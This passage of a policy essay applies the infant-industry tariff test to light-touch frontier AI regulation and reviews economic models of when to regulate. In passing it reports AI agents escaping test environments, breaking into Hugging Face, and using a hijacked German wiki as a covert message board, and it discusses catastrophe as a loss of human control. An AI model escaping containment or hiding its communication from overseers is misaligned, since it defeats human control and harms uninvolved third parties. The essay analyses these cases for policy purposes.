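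Buyers should pay $60 for a bicycle even while it costs $100 to make, because an extra bicycle really costs the country $60 at every stage. The industry has to make its expensive first 10 million bicycles at some point, and an extra one today moves each later bicycle one place further down the learning curve. In total, the country ends up with one more bicycle made at the final cost of $60.

If the industry makes 2 million bicycles a year, learning takes five years and the subsidy runs as follows.

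| Year | Average cost of a bicycle | Average subsidy | Total subsidy for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $96 | $36 | $72 million |
| 2 | $88 | $28 | $56 million |
| 3 | $80 | $20 | $40 million |
| 4 | $72 | $12 | $24 million |
| 5 | $64 | $4 | $8 million |
| 6 onwards | $60 | $0 | $0 |

The subsidies add up to $200 million, which Melitz calls the fixed learning cost. On a graph of unit cost against cumulative output, it is the area between the learning curve and the floor. That area is a triangle 10 million bicycles wide and $40 high, so it equals half of 10 million times $40, or $200 million. The cost is fixed because it depends only on the learning curve. The extra cost of making the 10 million bicycles is the same whether the industry makes them quickly or slowly, with a subsidy or behind a tariff.

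The country then has to compare that cost with the benefit. The yearly gain is the difference between how well off the country is when buyers can get the domestic bicycle at its final cost and how well off it is when they can get only the import. Protection passes if

yearly gain × number of years > fixed learning cost

or, in Melitz's notation,

T × (W̄ − W₀) > ∫ [c(Q) − c̄] dQ, with Q running from 0 to Q̄.

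T is the number of years the government plans for, W̄ is the country's yearly welfare with the mature industry, and W₀ is its yearly welfare without the industry. On the right, c(Q) is the unit cost after Q units, c̄ is the final unit cost, and Q̄ is the output at which learning ends.

Suppose the yearly gain is $15 million. Over 20 years that adds up to $300 million, which is more than $200 million, so protection passes. Over 10 years it adds up to only $150 million, so protection fails. Protection breaks even after 13 years and four months. A supporter and an opponent could agree on every fact about the industry and still disagree about protecting it, because only one of them expects people to be riding the same kind of bicycle in 20 years.

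If learning were half as fast, so that the cost took 20 million bicycles to fall to $60, the triangle would be twice as wide and the learning cost would be $400 million. Protection would then fail over 20 years as well, even though the industry would still reach the same final cost. Melitz makes the general point that, however low the final cost, an industry is not worth protecting if its starting cost is high enough and its learning is slow enough.

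Melitz left interest out of this version because he expected learning to take years, not decades. That simplification is reasonable for many industries, but Bastable was right to insist on counting interest, because it can decide a close case. If the government pays the subsidies in the table and interest is 5 percent, the 20 years of gains are worth about $187 million today and the subsidies about $180 million, so protection barely passes. At 6 percent, the gains are worth about $172 million and the subsidies about $176 million, so it fails.

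### Catching up may not be enough

The yearly gain depends partly on how different the domestic product is from the import. Suppose the local industry's final cost is the same as its foreign rival's. If the two bicycles are also nearly identical, buyers gain almost nothing from having both, and Melitz finds that protection is never worth its cost. The industry competes without help and meets Mill's condition, but the country has spent $200 million to get a bicycle it could already buy. To pass, the industry has to offer buyers something different from the import or end up with significantly lower costs.

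In Melitz's model, an industry can also match the price of imports before the best subsidy falls to zero, though Mill's condition tends to treat these two events as one. Suppose the imported bicycle costs $80. The local industry can match that after making 5 million bicycles, halfway through its third year, and on Mill's view it would then be able to do without help. But in Melitz's model the best subsidy is still $20 then, and it does not reach zero until the end of the fifth year, because other firms are still learning from each bicycle and its maker isn't paid for what they learn. A government that watched the industry's sales would end the subsidy in the third year, while one that watched its costs would continue until they stopped falling.

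This gives an industry that is already selling well a respectable argument for keeping its protection, but only if Kemp's condition still holds. If each firm now keeps what it learns to itself, lowering costs further is its own investment, and the reason for the subsidy has gone. Producers could also abuse this argument, since they usually know more about their future costs than the government does and can always say they have more to learn.

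Melitz acknowledged Baldwin's objection but did not try to answer it. In his model, firms learn by producing, so any policy that raises production also raises learning. He noted that policies aimed directly at creating and spreading knowledge deserve consideration, but that they would need a more detailed account of how firms learn. His calculation therefore suits a factory that improves with practice better than a laboratory.

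### Protection that fades by itself

The ideal subsidy in the table changes with every bicycle. Governments may lack the money for subsidies, and they can't easily rewrite a law each time an industry's costs fall. Melitz therefore asked which policy works best if a government can't pay subsidies and must set one fixed level of protection.

Without subsidies, the government has to protect the industry by making imports more expensive or scarcer, which harms the buyers who would have preferred them. Some industries that pass the test with a subsidy therefore fail it with a tariff. A tariff may not even get the industry started, because the first domestic bicycles might cost so much that nobody would buy one even if there were no imports.

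A government can raise the price of imports with a tariff or limit their number with a quota. The two would have the same effect if the government could adjust them freely, but their effects differ when they stay fixed. A fixed $10 tariff adds $10 to the price of every imported bicycle, whatever happens to the local industry. The effect of a fixed quota depends on how many imported bicycles people want. At first, local bicycles are expensive, so people want many more imports than the quota allows, and the shortage pushes up the price of imports. As local bicycles get cheaper, some buyers switch to them, the shortage eases and the price of imports falls.

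Melitz suggests setting the quota at the number of imports that people would buy once the local industry has matured. The quota then stops restricting imports when the industry matures, without anyone having to repeal it.

Unlike a fixed tariff, the quota in the bicycle example gives less protection as the local cost falls. Melitz measures how readily buyers swap one product for the other on a scale from 0, for unrelated products, to 1, for identical ones. In the simple version of his model, the quota has the same effect as a tariff equal to this measure times the gap between the current local cost and the final cost, once learning is over. If the measure is 0.5 and the final cost is $60, the quota works like a $20 tariff when a local bicycle costs $100, a $10 tariff when it costs $80, and no tariff at $60. A fixed $10 tariff gives less help than the quota while the cost is above $80 and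 more help afterwards. Once learning is over, the fixed tariff still makes imports $10 more expensive, for no purpose.

Melitz proves that for any fixed tariff, some fixed quota is better. He picks the quota that leads the local industry to make as many units in total, over the same period, as it would under the tariff. The learning cost is then identical, so the two policies differ only in how well they serve the country along the way. The quota does better because it gives more protection early, when the industry has most to learn, and less later. The result still holds if the government can occasionally change its policy at some cost. A fixed quota may even beat a fixed subsidy, which, like the tariff, doesn't shrink as the industry learns.

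A quota's advantage over a fixed tariff is largest for an industry that could not sell anything without help. The tariff has to be high enough for the first bicycles to sell, and it stays that high after the industry has grown up. Melitz finds that in some cases the quota is so much better that it would be worth having even if the government collected no money from it.

Setting a quota also takes less information than setting the ideal subsidy or tariff, which requires officials to know how fast the industry is learning. The firms may know, but they have a strong reason to mislead officials who will use the answer to decide how much help they get. For a quota, officials need to know only the foreign cost, the final domestic cost and what buyers want. The final domestic cost is hard to know, however. Melitz assumes that the government knows this cost but is uncertain about the path to it,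 and he concedes that uncertainty about the final cost would affect the policy's design. Officials can make a fair guess when a mature foreign industry already exists, but they would have little evidence to use for a technology that nobody has yet perfected.

Melitz acknowledges that quotas have other faults. They usually bring in less revenue than tariffs, and they weaken competition if the local firms are few and powerful. A foreign maker facing a tariff can respond to a local price rise by selling more, but a quota prevents this. His model avoids the competition problem by assuming many competing firms. He does not recommend quotas in general, but presents them as attractive when the government is confident that costs will fall and equally confident that it will never manage to repeal whatever protection it introduces.

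That confidence about costs is essential, because the quota's protection fades only if the industry learns. If the bicycle industry's cost stays at $80, the quota keeps working like a $10 tariff for as long as the law is in force, even though the industry has failed. To end protection in that case, a government needs something else, such as an expiry date or a limit like List's on how much help an industry may need. Mill asked for both a falling duty and a strict time limit.

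## Does an argument about tariffs carry over to regulation?

Economists designed the Mill–Bastable test for tariffs and subsidies, which are government interventions, whereas under a light-touch regime the government mostly doesn't intervene. A libertarian can therefore oppose both tariffs and AI rules without contradiction, because both interfere with trade.

The comparison still has some basis. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research center that favors a light touch, argued in *Federal Preemption and AI Regulation* (2025) that heavy regulation is in effect a tax on firms. If so, excusing a young industry from a rule is like giving it a tax break, such as the exemption from duty on raw materials that Hamilton recommended to Congress. The proposed ten-year moratorium was also an active measure, since Congress would have forbidden the states to act.

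### The two cases side by side

Suppose the local bicycle company spends $130 on each bicycle, including $30 for a brake test that the law requires. Instead of imposing a tariff, the government could excuse the company from the test for five years. Its cost would fall to $100, the price of the import, and buyers would pay nothing extra. At 10,000 bicycles a year, the company would save $1.5 million over the five years, the same amount that the tariff cost buyers.

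Pedestrians might pay for the exemption instead. If weak brakes cause them $100,000 of injuries each year, the exemption costs them $500,000 over five years, a third of what buyers paid under the tariff. A single accident costing $5 million would make the exemption more than three times as expensive as the tariff. But if the test would never have caught a bad brake, the exemption costs nobody anything.

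| | Tariff on bicycles | No binding rules for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | Every domestic maker | Every developer that the missing rule would have covered |
| From what | Foreign competitors | Legal duties and their cost |
| Who pays | Buyers, through higher prices | Whoever suffers harm that the rule would have prevented |
| Size of the cost | Fairly predictable | Unknown, possibly very large |
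| What people learn | Makers learn to lower their costs | Developers learn to make models safe; lawmakers learn which rules work |
| The rival | An established foreign maker | Mainly China, which is behind |

Light-touch regulation does not keep out foreign competitors. A Chinese company selling a model in the United States would have the same freedom as an American one, so light-touch regulation helps American developers only if it lets them build better or cheaper models.

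The people harmed may also have no connection with the product. According to LawAI, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki and used it as a covert message board.

### Costs that fall on newcomers

Stout's best argument is about fixed costs. He says a start-up needs essentially the same legal analysis and compliance systems as a large corporation, and a company operating nationally must meet the strictest requirements of all the states at once. If compliance costs $2 million a year, that is 0.02 percent of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in sales, but 40 percent for one with $5 million.

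A rule that only large companies can afford protects them from new competitors, much as a tariff would. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) makes this point about requiring government approval before models are released. On this view, light-touch regulation is closer to free trade than to protection.

It is uncertain how large the costs would be. Stout cites two estimates, but neither measures the cost of AI rules. One is a projection that the lack of a uniform American privacy law costs $98 billion to $112 billion a year. The other comes from a study in which compliance costs acted like a 2.5 percent tax on profits and reduced innovation by about 5.4 percent.

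Much of this argument supports one federal rule instead of fifty state ones, rather than no rule at all. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI Framework*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) said that a federal framework could help consumers and industry if it overrode state law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) doubted that federal law needed to override state law in every area, but thought the case for federal regulation was strongest in model development.

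Lawmakers can also spare start-ups by regulating only large developers, as California does. Yet in his submission to the House working group, *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) wanted a moratorium that would, "at a minimum", stop states from regulating frontier models. The cost to small firms is a weak reason to stop them, though start-ups that build on a large developer's model might pay indirectly.

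Thierer gave better reasons that September in his testimony at the hearing *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), though they mostly concern which government should regulate. He argued that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence that federal officials have. He wanted the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to oversee the safety of frontier models, and he was open to new federal transparency or liability rules.

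### Rules written before the harms are known

AI covers many techniques with many uses. ICLE (2025) warned the White House that rules for such a loosely defined category lead to "targeting errors". The same rule can ban beneficial uses and miss harmful ones. *Is There a Federal AI Framework?* (Huddleston, 2026) compares presuming in 2026 to know where AI is headed to presuming in 1996 to know where the internet was headed.

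Joshua Levine, writing for the Cato Institute, adds that regulation also keeps some products from ever appearing, a loss nobody can observe. He argues that manufacturers would automate more slowly and at greater expense if they needed approval each time they altered a model or gave it a new task. Thierer would use a moratorium to find out which problems deserve regulation and to test predictions and policies before turning them into rules.

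The economist Raghuram Rajan accepts part of this argument. In Chicago Booth's *AI Doesn’t Need One-Size-Fits-All Regulation*, he writes that developers who can experiment freely also have time to find cheap ways to fix their systems' errors. Even a supervised trial with a few users may miss the unexpected uses that a wide release would reveal. But he warns, citing crypto, that Americans tend to wait to regulate an industry until it is large enough to matter, and by then it is powerful enough to shape its own rules. Mill had the same worry about tariffs, and it applies just as well to an absence of regulation.

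Supporters of light-touch regulation also treat success differently from Mill. In May 2026, after new models had shown that they could find and exploit software flaws cheaply, some Trump officials wanted tighter control. In the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), Londono called backing away from light-touch regulation because the technology had improved "a textbook overcorrection" and favored voluntary testing through CAISI. Under an infant-industry tariff, a better product is a reason to end the protection. Londono's position is consistent if he thinks light rules also suit a mature technology, but then he isn't making an infant-industry argument.

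### Does general law reach the harm?

A moratorium on AI-specific rules would leave other laws in force. Victims could still sue a developer for negligence or a defective product, and officials could still enforce laws on fraud and discrimination. The Cato Institute notes that state attorneys general from New Jersey to California have recognized that such laws already apply to AI. Stout prefers this older law because courts have refined it over decades and it lets companies try things first and pay for harm afterwards. For example, he thinks that if an employer's software rejects applicants because of their race, existing discrimination law is enough to handle the case.

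This argument is persuasive for familiar harms, but a company can pay for harm afterwards only if it has the money. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that would cost other people $100 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year. But the developer can lose only $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year. It would not pay $50 million a year for a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the country would gain. An essay on the legal site Lawfare calls this the judgment-proof problem and proposes making frontier AI developers jointly liable for whatever one of them can't pay.

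Insurance might help, since insurers could charge more for riskier models. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers withdrawing from AI and urges Congress to prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses that the private market cannot absorb. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that a single failure could cause losses too large for any victim or insurer to bear.

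Lawsuits may also discourage safety research. In the 2026 law article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for holding developers liable, but he expects the threat of liability to discourage them from investigating and disclosing new risks. A developer that finds a danger may create evidence for a future plaintiff. Ramakrishnan concludes that government or neutral experts need the power to make sure developers investigate.

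AEI doubts that officials could do much better. Developers have full access to their own models and still can't predict or eliminate false answers, so a government certificate of safety might give the public false confidence. That is a good reason not to certify models as safe, but a weaker objection to requiring developers to test their models and report what they find.

Stout's argument does not extend to existential risks, which he regards as a matter for Congress, not the states. So even if he is right about bias and fraud, Congress would still have to decide what to do about the worst risks of frontier models.

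### A rival that is behind

In the original argument for tariffs, an infant industry has to catch up with an older foreign one. But Thierer calls the United States "the undisputed global leader" in almost every segment of computing and digital commerce. Levine reports that 36 of the world's 50 largest technology firms are American and 3 are European, and that American start-ups attracted 165 percent more venture capital than European ones in 2023.

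Levine thinks regulation is a key reason for Europe's weakness. The AI Act can't explain an investment gap in 2023, because it came into force in August 2024, but older European rules, such as the privacy law, may have contributed. If light rules did produce the American lead, they have already done what a temporary tariff is supposed to do.

Thierer would answer that America's lead may not last. In April 2025 he said China was rapidly catching up, and he feared that a wave of state laws on frontier models would devastate American innovation and investment. The risk of losing the lead is a reason to keep the burden of rules low. But it supports having no rules only if rules would slow American developers enough to matter and Chinese developers face lighter ones.

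China regulates its AI companies more heavily than the United States does in at least one respect. The James Madison Institute explains that China's algorithm registry began as a light requirement after release, but turned into licensing when regulators withheld approval until a model's safety and politics satisfied them. This veto covers what the Chinese public may use, so it need not slow the training of new models. The institute cites the registry to warn Washington against vetting models, since officials could use their veto to extract concessions from developers.

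### Does one developer's knowledge reach the others?

Kemp accepted protection only if the learning benefits someone besides the firm that pays for it. Developers have a strong private reason to learn how to make models more capable, because they can sell the result. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) cites a projection of $10.3 trillion in spending on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. Investors who commit such sums presumably expect to recover them even if competitors copy some of what the developers learn. Strict rules might reduce that spending, but the reduction would not show that Kemp's condition holds.

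The argument is more likely to hold for safety. If one developer discovers how to keep its agents inside a test environment, outsiders such as the owners of the German wiki benefit without paying anything. Other developers benefit too, if they can copy the method. Because a developer gets only part of the gain from such a discovery, it will probably spend too little on looking for one.

However, this copying may not happen. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes frontier developers' practices as often highly opaque. If a company keeps a lesson to itself, other companies cannot use it to prevent accidents, and lawmakers cannot use it to write better rules.

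Light-touch regulation does little to solve either problem. Baldwin's objection to tariffs, that they reward output rather than discovery, applies here too. Sparing developers from rules encourages them to build more models, and may leave them more money for safety research, but it doesn't make that research more profitable. The government could pay for the research directly, or it could require tests and incident reports. California's reporting duty can make a company disclose knowledge it would otherwise have kept private. Reports may need to stay confidential, because publishing a security flaw also helps attackers.

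A rule can produce learning as well as delay it. Rajan hopes that American developers who want to sell in Europe will find cheap ways to meet its stricter standards and then use them in the United States, though he admits that reality will probably be messier. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* that the United States must make breakthroughs in understanding, testing and securing frontier models to dominate the field. If they are right, well-designed tests would help the United States compete with China.

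### The test restated for regulation

Mill's condition for protecting an industry was that it should eventually survive without protection. That condition is of little use for frontier AI developers that could afford to comply with regulation now. For them, light-touch regulation should require good reason to expect that, by a stated time, developers will know how to meet a regulatory duty at a reasonable cost and officials will know enough to write it well. Mill's strict time limit can apply unchanged.

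Bastable's comparison of gains and losses also survives, but the entries change. Waiting is worthwhile if

compliance costs saved + benefits that an early rule would have blocked + value of a better rule later > harm that the early rule would have prevented.

In the brake example, the company saves $1.5 million. If the other two gains are zero, the exemption meets the condition if the test would have prevented $500,000 of injuries, but not if it would have prevented $5 million. The right-hand side includes harm to outsiders, but only harm that the rule would have prevented. Stout suspects that many state laws would protect consumers very little, and if so, waiting would do little harm.

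Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, put the potential harm from light-touch regulation far higher. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. They agree that a light touch brings fast economic benefits, but they expect advanced AI to cause human extinction by default and think it could take decades to learn how to prevent this. No plausible saving in compliance costs would outweigh that harm. Their dispute with Stout is mostly about how large the harm might be and whether a rule could prevent it.

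A further condition, drawn from Kemp, is that the waiting period must produce knowledge that reaches other developers or the government, and that a rule could not produce the same knowledge sooner. Stout wants federal agencies to spend a moratorium gathering data and building expertise, and Winter and Bullock want the government to build its capacity to regulate while avoiding overregulation. A moratorium without this kind of work would fail the condition even if the industry thrived.

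The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Bastable put it on whoever asks for protection, while Stout expects whoever asks for a new rule to show that existing law is inadequate. Stout's approach is reasonable when the only people at risk are customers who know what they are buying. Bastable's is fairer when a failure could injure people who never agreed to the risk, especially since the developer holds most of the evidence.

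## When does it pay to wait before regulating?

Waiting leads to a better rule only if officials learn something in the meantime and can still act on it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that these conditions seldom hold at the same time, a problem known as Collingridge's dilemma. His best-known sentence, quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." He went on to say that once the need is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

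*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why a technology becomes harder to control over time. People and institutions adapt to it, and those with an interest in keeping it obstruct any change. With AI, those opponents might be hospitals that have reorganized their work around a model, or pension funds that own shares in its developer.

Whether a government should act early or late depends on how likely and how harmful each mistake is, so the answer doesn't follow from the dilemma alone.

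### A two-period example

Suppose unregulated AI is worth $10 billion a period to a country. A rule would cut this to $7 billion but remove all harm. Without the rule, there is a 30 percent chance that AI does $15 billion of harm in every period and a 70 percent chance that it does none. Officials can find out which case they are in only by leaving AI unregulated for one period. If they regulate at once, no harm appears either way, so they never learn whether the country needed the rule.

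Regulating from the start yields $7 billion in each of the two periods, or $14 billion in total. Waiting yields an average of 10 − 0.3 × 15 = $5.5 billion in the first period. Officials then know whether AI is harmful and pass the rule only if it is, so the second period yields an average of 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 10 = $9.1 billion. Waiting therefore yields $14.6 billion on average, $0.6 billion more than regulating from the start. The knowledge adds $2.1 billion in the second period, which more than offsets the $1.5 billion lost in the first.

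But the government may no longer be able to pass the rule, perhaps because the industry has by then acquired enough allies to block it. Call the chance of this q. If AI is harmful and the rule fails, the second period yields 10 − 15 = −$5 billion instead of $7 billion, a loss of $12 billion. AI is harmful in 30 percent of cases, so the average loss is 3.6q, and

value of waiting = 14.6 − 3.6q.

Waiting loses to regulating at once when q exceeds one in six.

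Officials may also fail to notice the harm or connect it with AI. They would then leave AI unregulated in the second period too, so a one-in-six chance of missing the harm is as bad as a one-in-six chance of being unable to act. Because the two risks compound, even a 10 percent chance of each means that officials notice the harm and pass the rule in just 81 percent of the harmful cases. Waiting is better only if they do both in more than 83 percent.

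The result also depends on the size of the harm. If the harm is $17 billion a period instead of $15 billion, waiting yields the same as regulating immediately, even if officials always learn the truth and can always act on it.

### If time alone reveals the harm

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies a different kind of waiting, in which a country delays using a new technology. Companies would not delay long enough on their own, so a result that favors slow adoption usually also favors early regulation.

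In their model, every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology once

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the immediate gain, where Q_N and Q_O measure the quality of the new and old technologies and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss, where μ is the chance that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector would be stuck with the new technology. The bracket adds up what a stuck sector would lose from then on, which is the output of the old technology plus the amount by which the damage, δ, exceeds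 the output of the new one. The discount rate is ρ, and g_O and g_N are the two growth rates.

Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the estimated chance that one is coming. In an illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman put the initial chance at 20 percent, with an average wait of 20 years if a disaster is coming. The chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 quiet years and about 3 percent after 40. They also assume that a disaster would leave half of the sectors stuck with the new technology, that damage is one to five times a sector's output, and that the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year against 2 percent for the old. Under these assumptions, the formula has the least dangerous sectors switch to the new technology after about 18 years and the most dangerous after a little over 40.

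If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. A better technology spreads more slowly in this model because the damage grows with its abilities. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a few years' delay matters less and avoiding a permanent disaster matters more.

In the model, private companies switch to the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on each sector's use of the technology could correct this, if officials knew enough to set one for every sector. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that a simpler policy can improve on no regulation. It bans the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough and leaves other sectors free to use it. This reverses the order of an infant-industry policy, because the rules are strictest while the technology is young.

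The recommendation depends on the assumption that people learn about the danger over time, whether or not they use the technology. Under the same assumption, the government in the two-period example can instead regulate first and repeal the rule if AI proves harmless, because it would learn the truth after one period even with the rule in force.

| Policy | Yield if AI is harmless | Yield if AI is harmful | Average |
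|---|---|---|---|
| Never regulate | $20 billion | −$10 billion | $11 billion |
| Regulate in both periods | $14 billion | $14 billion | $14 billion |
| Wait, then decide | $20 billion | $2 billion | $14.6 billion |
| Regulate, then decide (possible only if the truth comes out anyway) | $17 billion | $14 billion | $16.1 billion |

Regulating first is now clearly the best policy, but waiting is better again if the chance that the government keeps a rule it no longer needs is above about 71 percent. That chance may not be small, since Winter and Bullock argue that regulatory regimes tend to be harder to change than people expect.

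Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by saying that people can gradually recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread. They concede that early use might speed up learning or might itself raise the risk, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse. They also say the numbers are hugely uncertain, so the 40 and 60 years are not forecasts. The model is also hard to apply to frontier AI because it is about which sectors use a technology. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, and a ban on using AI in banks or schools would not have prevented that.

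### If only use reveals the harm

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, changed the assumption about learning in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He supposes that harm shows up only when people use AI. If AI is harmful, officials have a 50 percent chance of finding out when half of its possible users adopt it, and are certain to find out when everyone does.

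Let b be the benefit of adoption in each of two periods, d the damage in each if AI is harmful, and μ the chance that it is. A government that could learn nothing would allow adoption if μ were below b/d. One that can learn, and can reverse adoption later, should allow it if

b − μd + (1 − μ)b > 0, or μ < 2b/(b + d),

when both periods count equally. The first two terms are the expected gain in the first period. The last is the gain in the second, which the country collects only if AI proves harmless. (The manuscript's general formula has a minus sign in the denominator, apparently a slip, because the payoff from which Gans derives it gives a plus.)

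In the two-period example, leaving AI unregulated gains $3 billion over having the rule and risks $15 billion. Without learning, the cut-off is a 20 percent chance of harm (3/15), so officials who put the chance at 30 percent would regulate. With learning, the cut-off rises to 33 percent (6/18), so the same officials should wait. They expect to lose money in the first period, but they gain information they can use in the second.

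Gans compared four cases with what a government would do if it could learn nothing. In his terms, an optimist would still allow adoption in that situation, and a pessimist would not.

| How officials learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By letting people use AI | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists sometimes adopt faster |
| In a laboratory, without use | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists don't change |

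Gans agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that an optimist should slow down if adoption is irreversible. They disagree because he thinks officials may learn about harm only from use, a reason to hurry that their model lacks. With the numbers in the two-period example, irreversible adoption would rule out even a small trial.

Each assumption fits some harms better than others. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess before people seriously use AI. Generative AI may discourage students at first by making assessment harder, but teach them more over several years. A short test would show only the discouragement. But testers can measure a model's hacking ability before the model goes on sale, and developers discovered during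 testing that their agents could escape. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for AI's social effects than for dangerous abilities. A rule that requires testing also produces knowledge, unlike the rule in the example, which hides it.

Gans mostly sets aside catastrophes and considers harms on the scale of earlier information technology. Having everyone use AI for a period to see what goes wrong is a reasonable experiment if the worst outcome is a bad school year, but not if a single failure could kill a great many people. In his Project Syndicate column *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause. That is sensible, but the reversible version of his model gives it little support. In that version, a 10 percent trial has only a 10 percent chance of revealing the harm, so the best policy is always full adoption or none. Small trials are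 worthwhile if their chance of revealing the harm is more than proportional to their size, as it should be in a well-designed trial.

Gans later found in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* that making companies liable for harm works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. But the best approach depended heavily on how large the potential harm was relative to the benefits.

### Limits that move with the evidence

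A regulator may not know which kind of learning to expect, and developers usually know more than it does. Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, also at MIT, looked for rules that would work well despite both problems.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, imagine a company that learns about a technology's dangers while developing it. The company wants to continue more than the public does, because others would bear some of the harm or it would keep most of the gains. The regulator can't see what the company learns. They look for the policy that gives the public the best result in the worst case, however the company's learning turns out. They find that it is a fixed fee for taking part, no further charge up to a set level of development, and a ban on going beyond it.

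Below the limit, the company has no financial reason to ignore bad news. If it becomes worried enough to stop, the more cautious public would want it to stop too. The limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism". Suppose a laboratory works on dangerous viruses for years without an accident. Each year makes it just confident enough to continue, although a regulator with the same evidence would stop the research. If the government only taxed the research in proportion to its amount, the laboratory could continue until the public suffered a disaster. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the public's losses under such a tax have no upper bound.

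The regulator can move the limit as it learns more, but only on the basis of its own knowledge, so a company can't raise the limit just by being confident. A regulator without its own experts would have little basis for moving it.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that people can learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting. The best guarantee then comes from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may scale up the technology by each date. The regulator adjusts the cap as it learns. For example, a government might let a developer offer a new model to 1 million people this year, and to 10 million next year if nothing serious goes wrong. If something does, the cap stays at 1 million. The regulator sets the cap where it would stop scaling up if it ran the company itself with only its own information. The company can go more slowly if it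 knows of dangers the regulator doesn't.

They also show that this speed limit avoids time inconsistency, which arises when the best promise to make today is no longer the best one to keep later. For instance, a government might promise a tax break to companies that stop early, then later see no reason to grant it. Companies that expect this will ignore the promise. Under the adaptive speed limit, the regulator never reaches a date at which another policy would clearly serve the public better. No other policy with the same worst-case guarantee has this property.

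The proof assumes a regulator that wants what the public wants. A legislature that depends on the industry for jobs or donations might abandon the cap even while the public would benefit from keeping it. The model also assumes that the government can enforce the cap perfectly, and Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where to set it, who should decide or how to monitor it. In June 2026 they wrote that the 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. They thought policy action might still be some way off. The break-in at Hugging Face is a reason to doubt that, but their view fits their model, in which a cap can start high and fall below the expected path only if the evidence worsens.

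### Learning how to prevent the harm

The learning discussed so far is about whether AI is dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) studies how long developers need to learn to make it safe. Gan considers a government that promises both a risk ceiling and a development deadline. The ceiling limits the monthly risk of a catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The deadline limits how many months late any stage of AI's progress may arrive, so that a foreign rival can't overtake.

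Whether the government can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan illustrates this with judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, developers would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. The deadline allows 12 more months, or 30 in all.

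Without any safety research, just operating the final model would be about 57 times as risky as the ceiling allows, so developers must halve the risk nearly six times. If they devoted all their computing power to safety, each halving would take about 2.9 months and the whole task about 17 months. But if safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the task takes 34 months, and it is impossible to keep both promises under any rule. Keeping both requires safety research to be at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes.

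Gan also finds a policy that works if productivity is at least 69 percent of what he assumes. Developers spend the first year entirely on safety, then follow their original path a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so research that would have taken half of it takes only one-eighth, and developers can use the rest for more safety work. Even at 69 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years and get no service for the first 30 months. If the government can be sure that productivity is at least what Gan assumes, another version of the policy reduces customers' loss to 4.1 percent. If productivity is between 57 and 69 percent of what he assumes, he can't say whether any policy would work.

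Slowing down doesn't help if nobody learns anything in the extra time. If safety research achieves nothing, limits on research computing that extend the 18 months to 30 raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people are exposed to each dangerous model for longer.

These figures are based on one group's judgments, and others think the danger is much smaller. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. His productivity limits stay the same, though, if the starting risk and the ceiling change in proportion. A more serious weakness is that his main policy depends on lessons from early models still protecting people from later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless, safety research would have to be more productive than he assumes. He also assumes that outside assessors can measure the monthly risk and that developers will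 comply. Still, his argument gives a government that wants to wait a specific question to answer, which is how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

### Preparing to regulate

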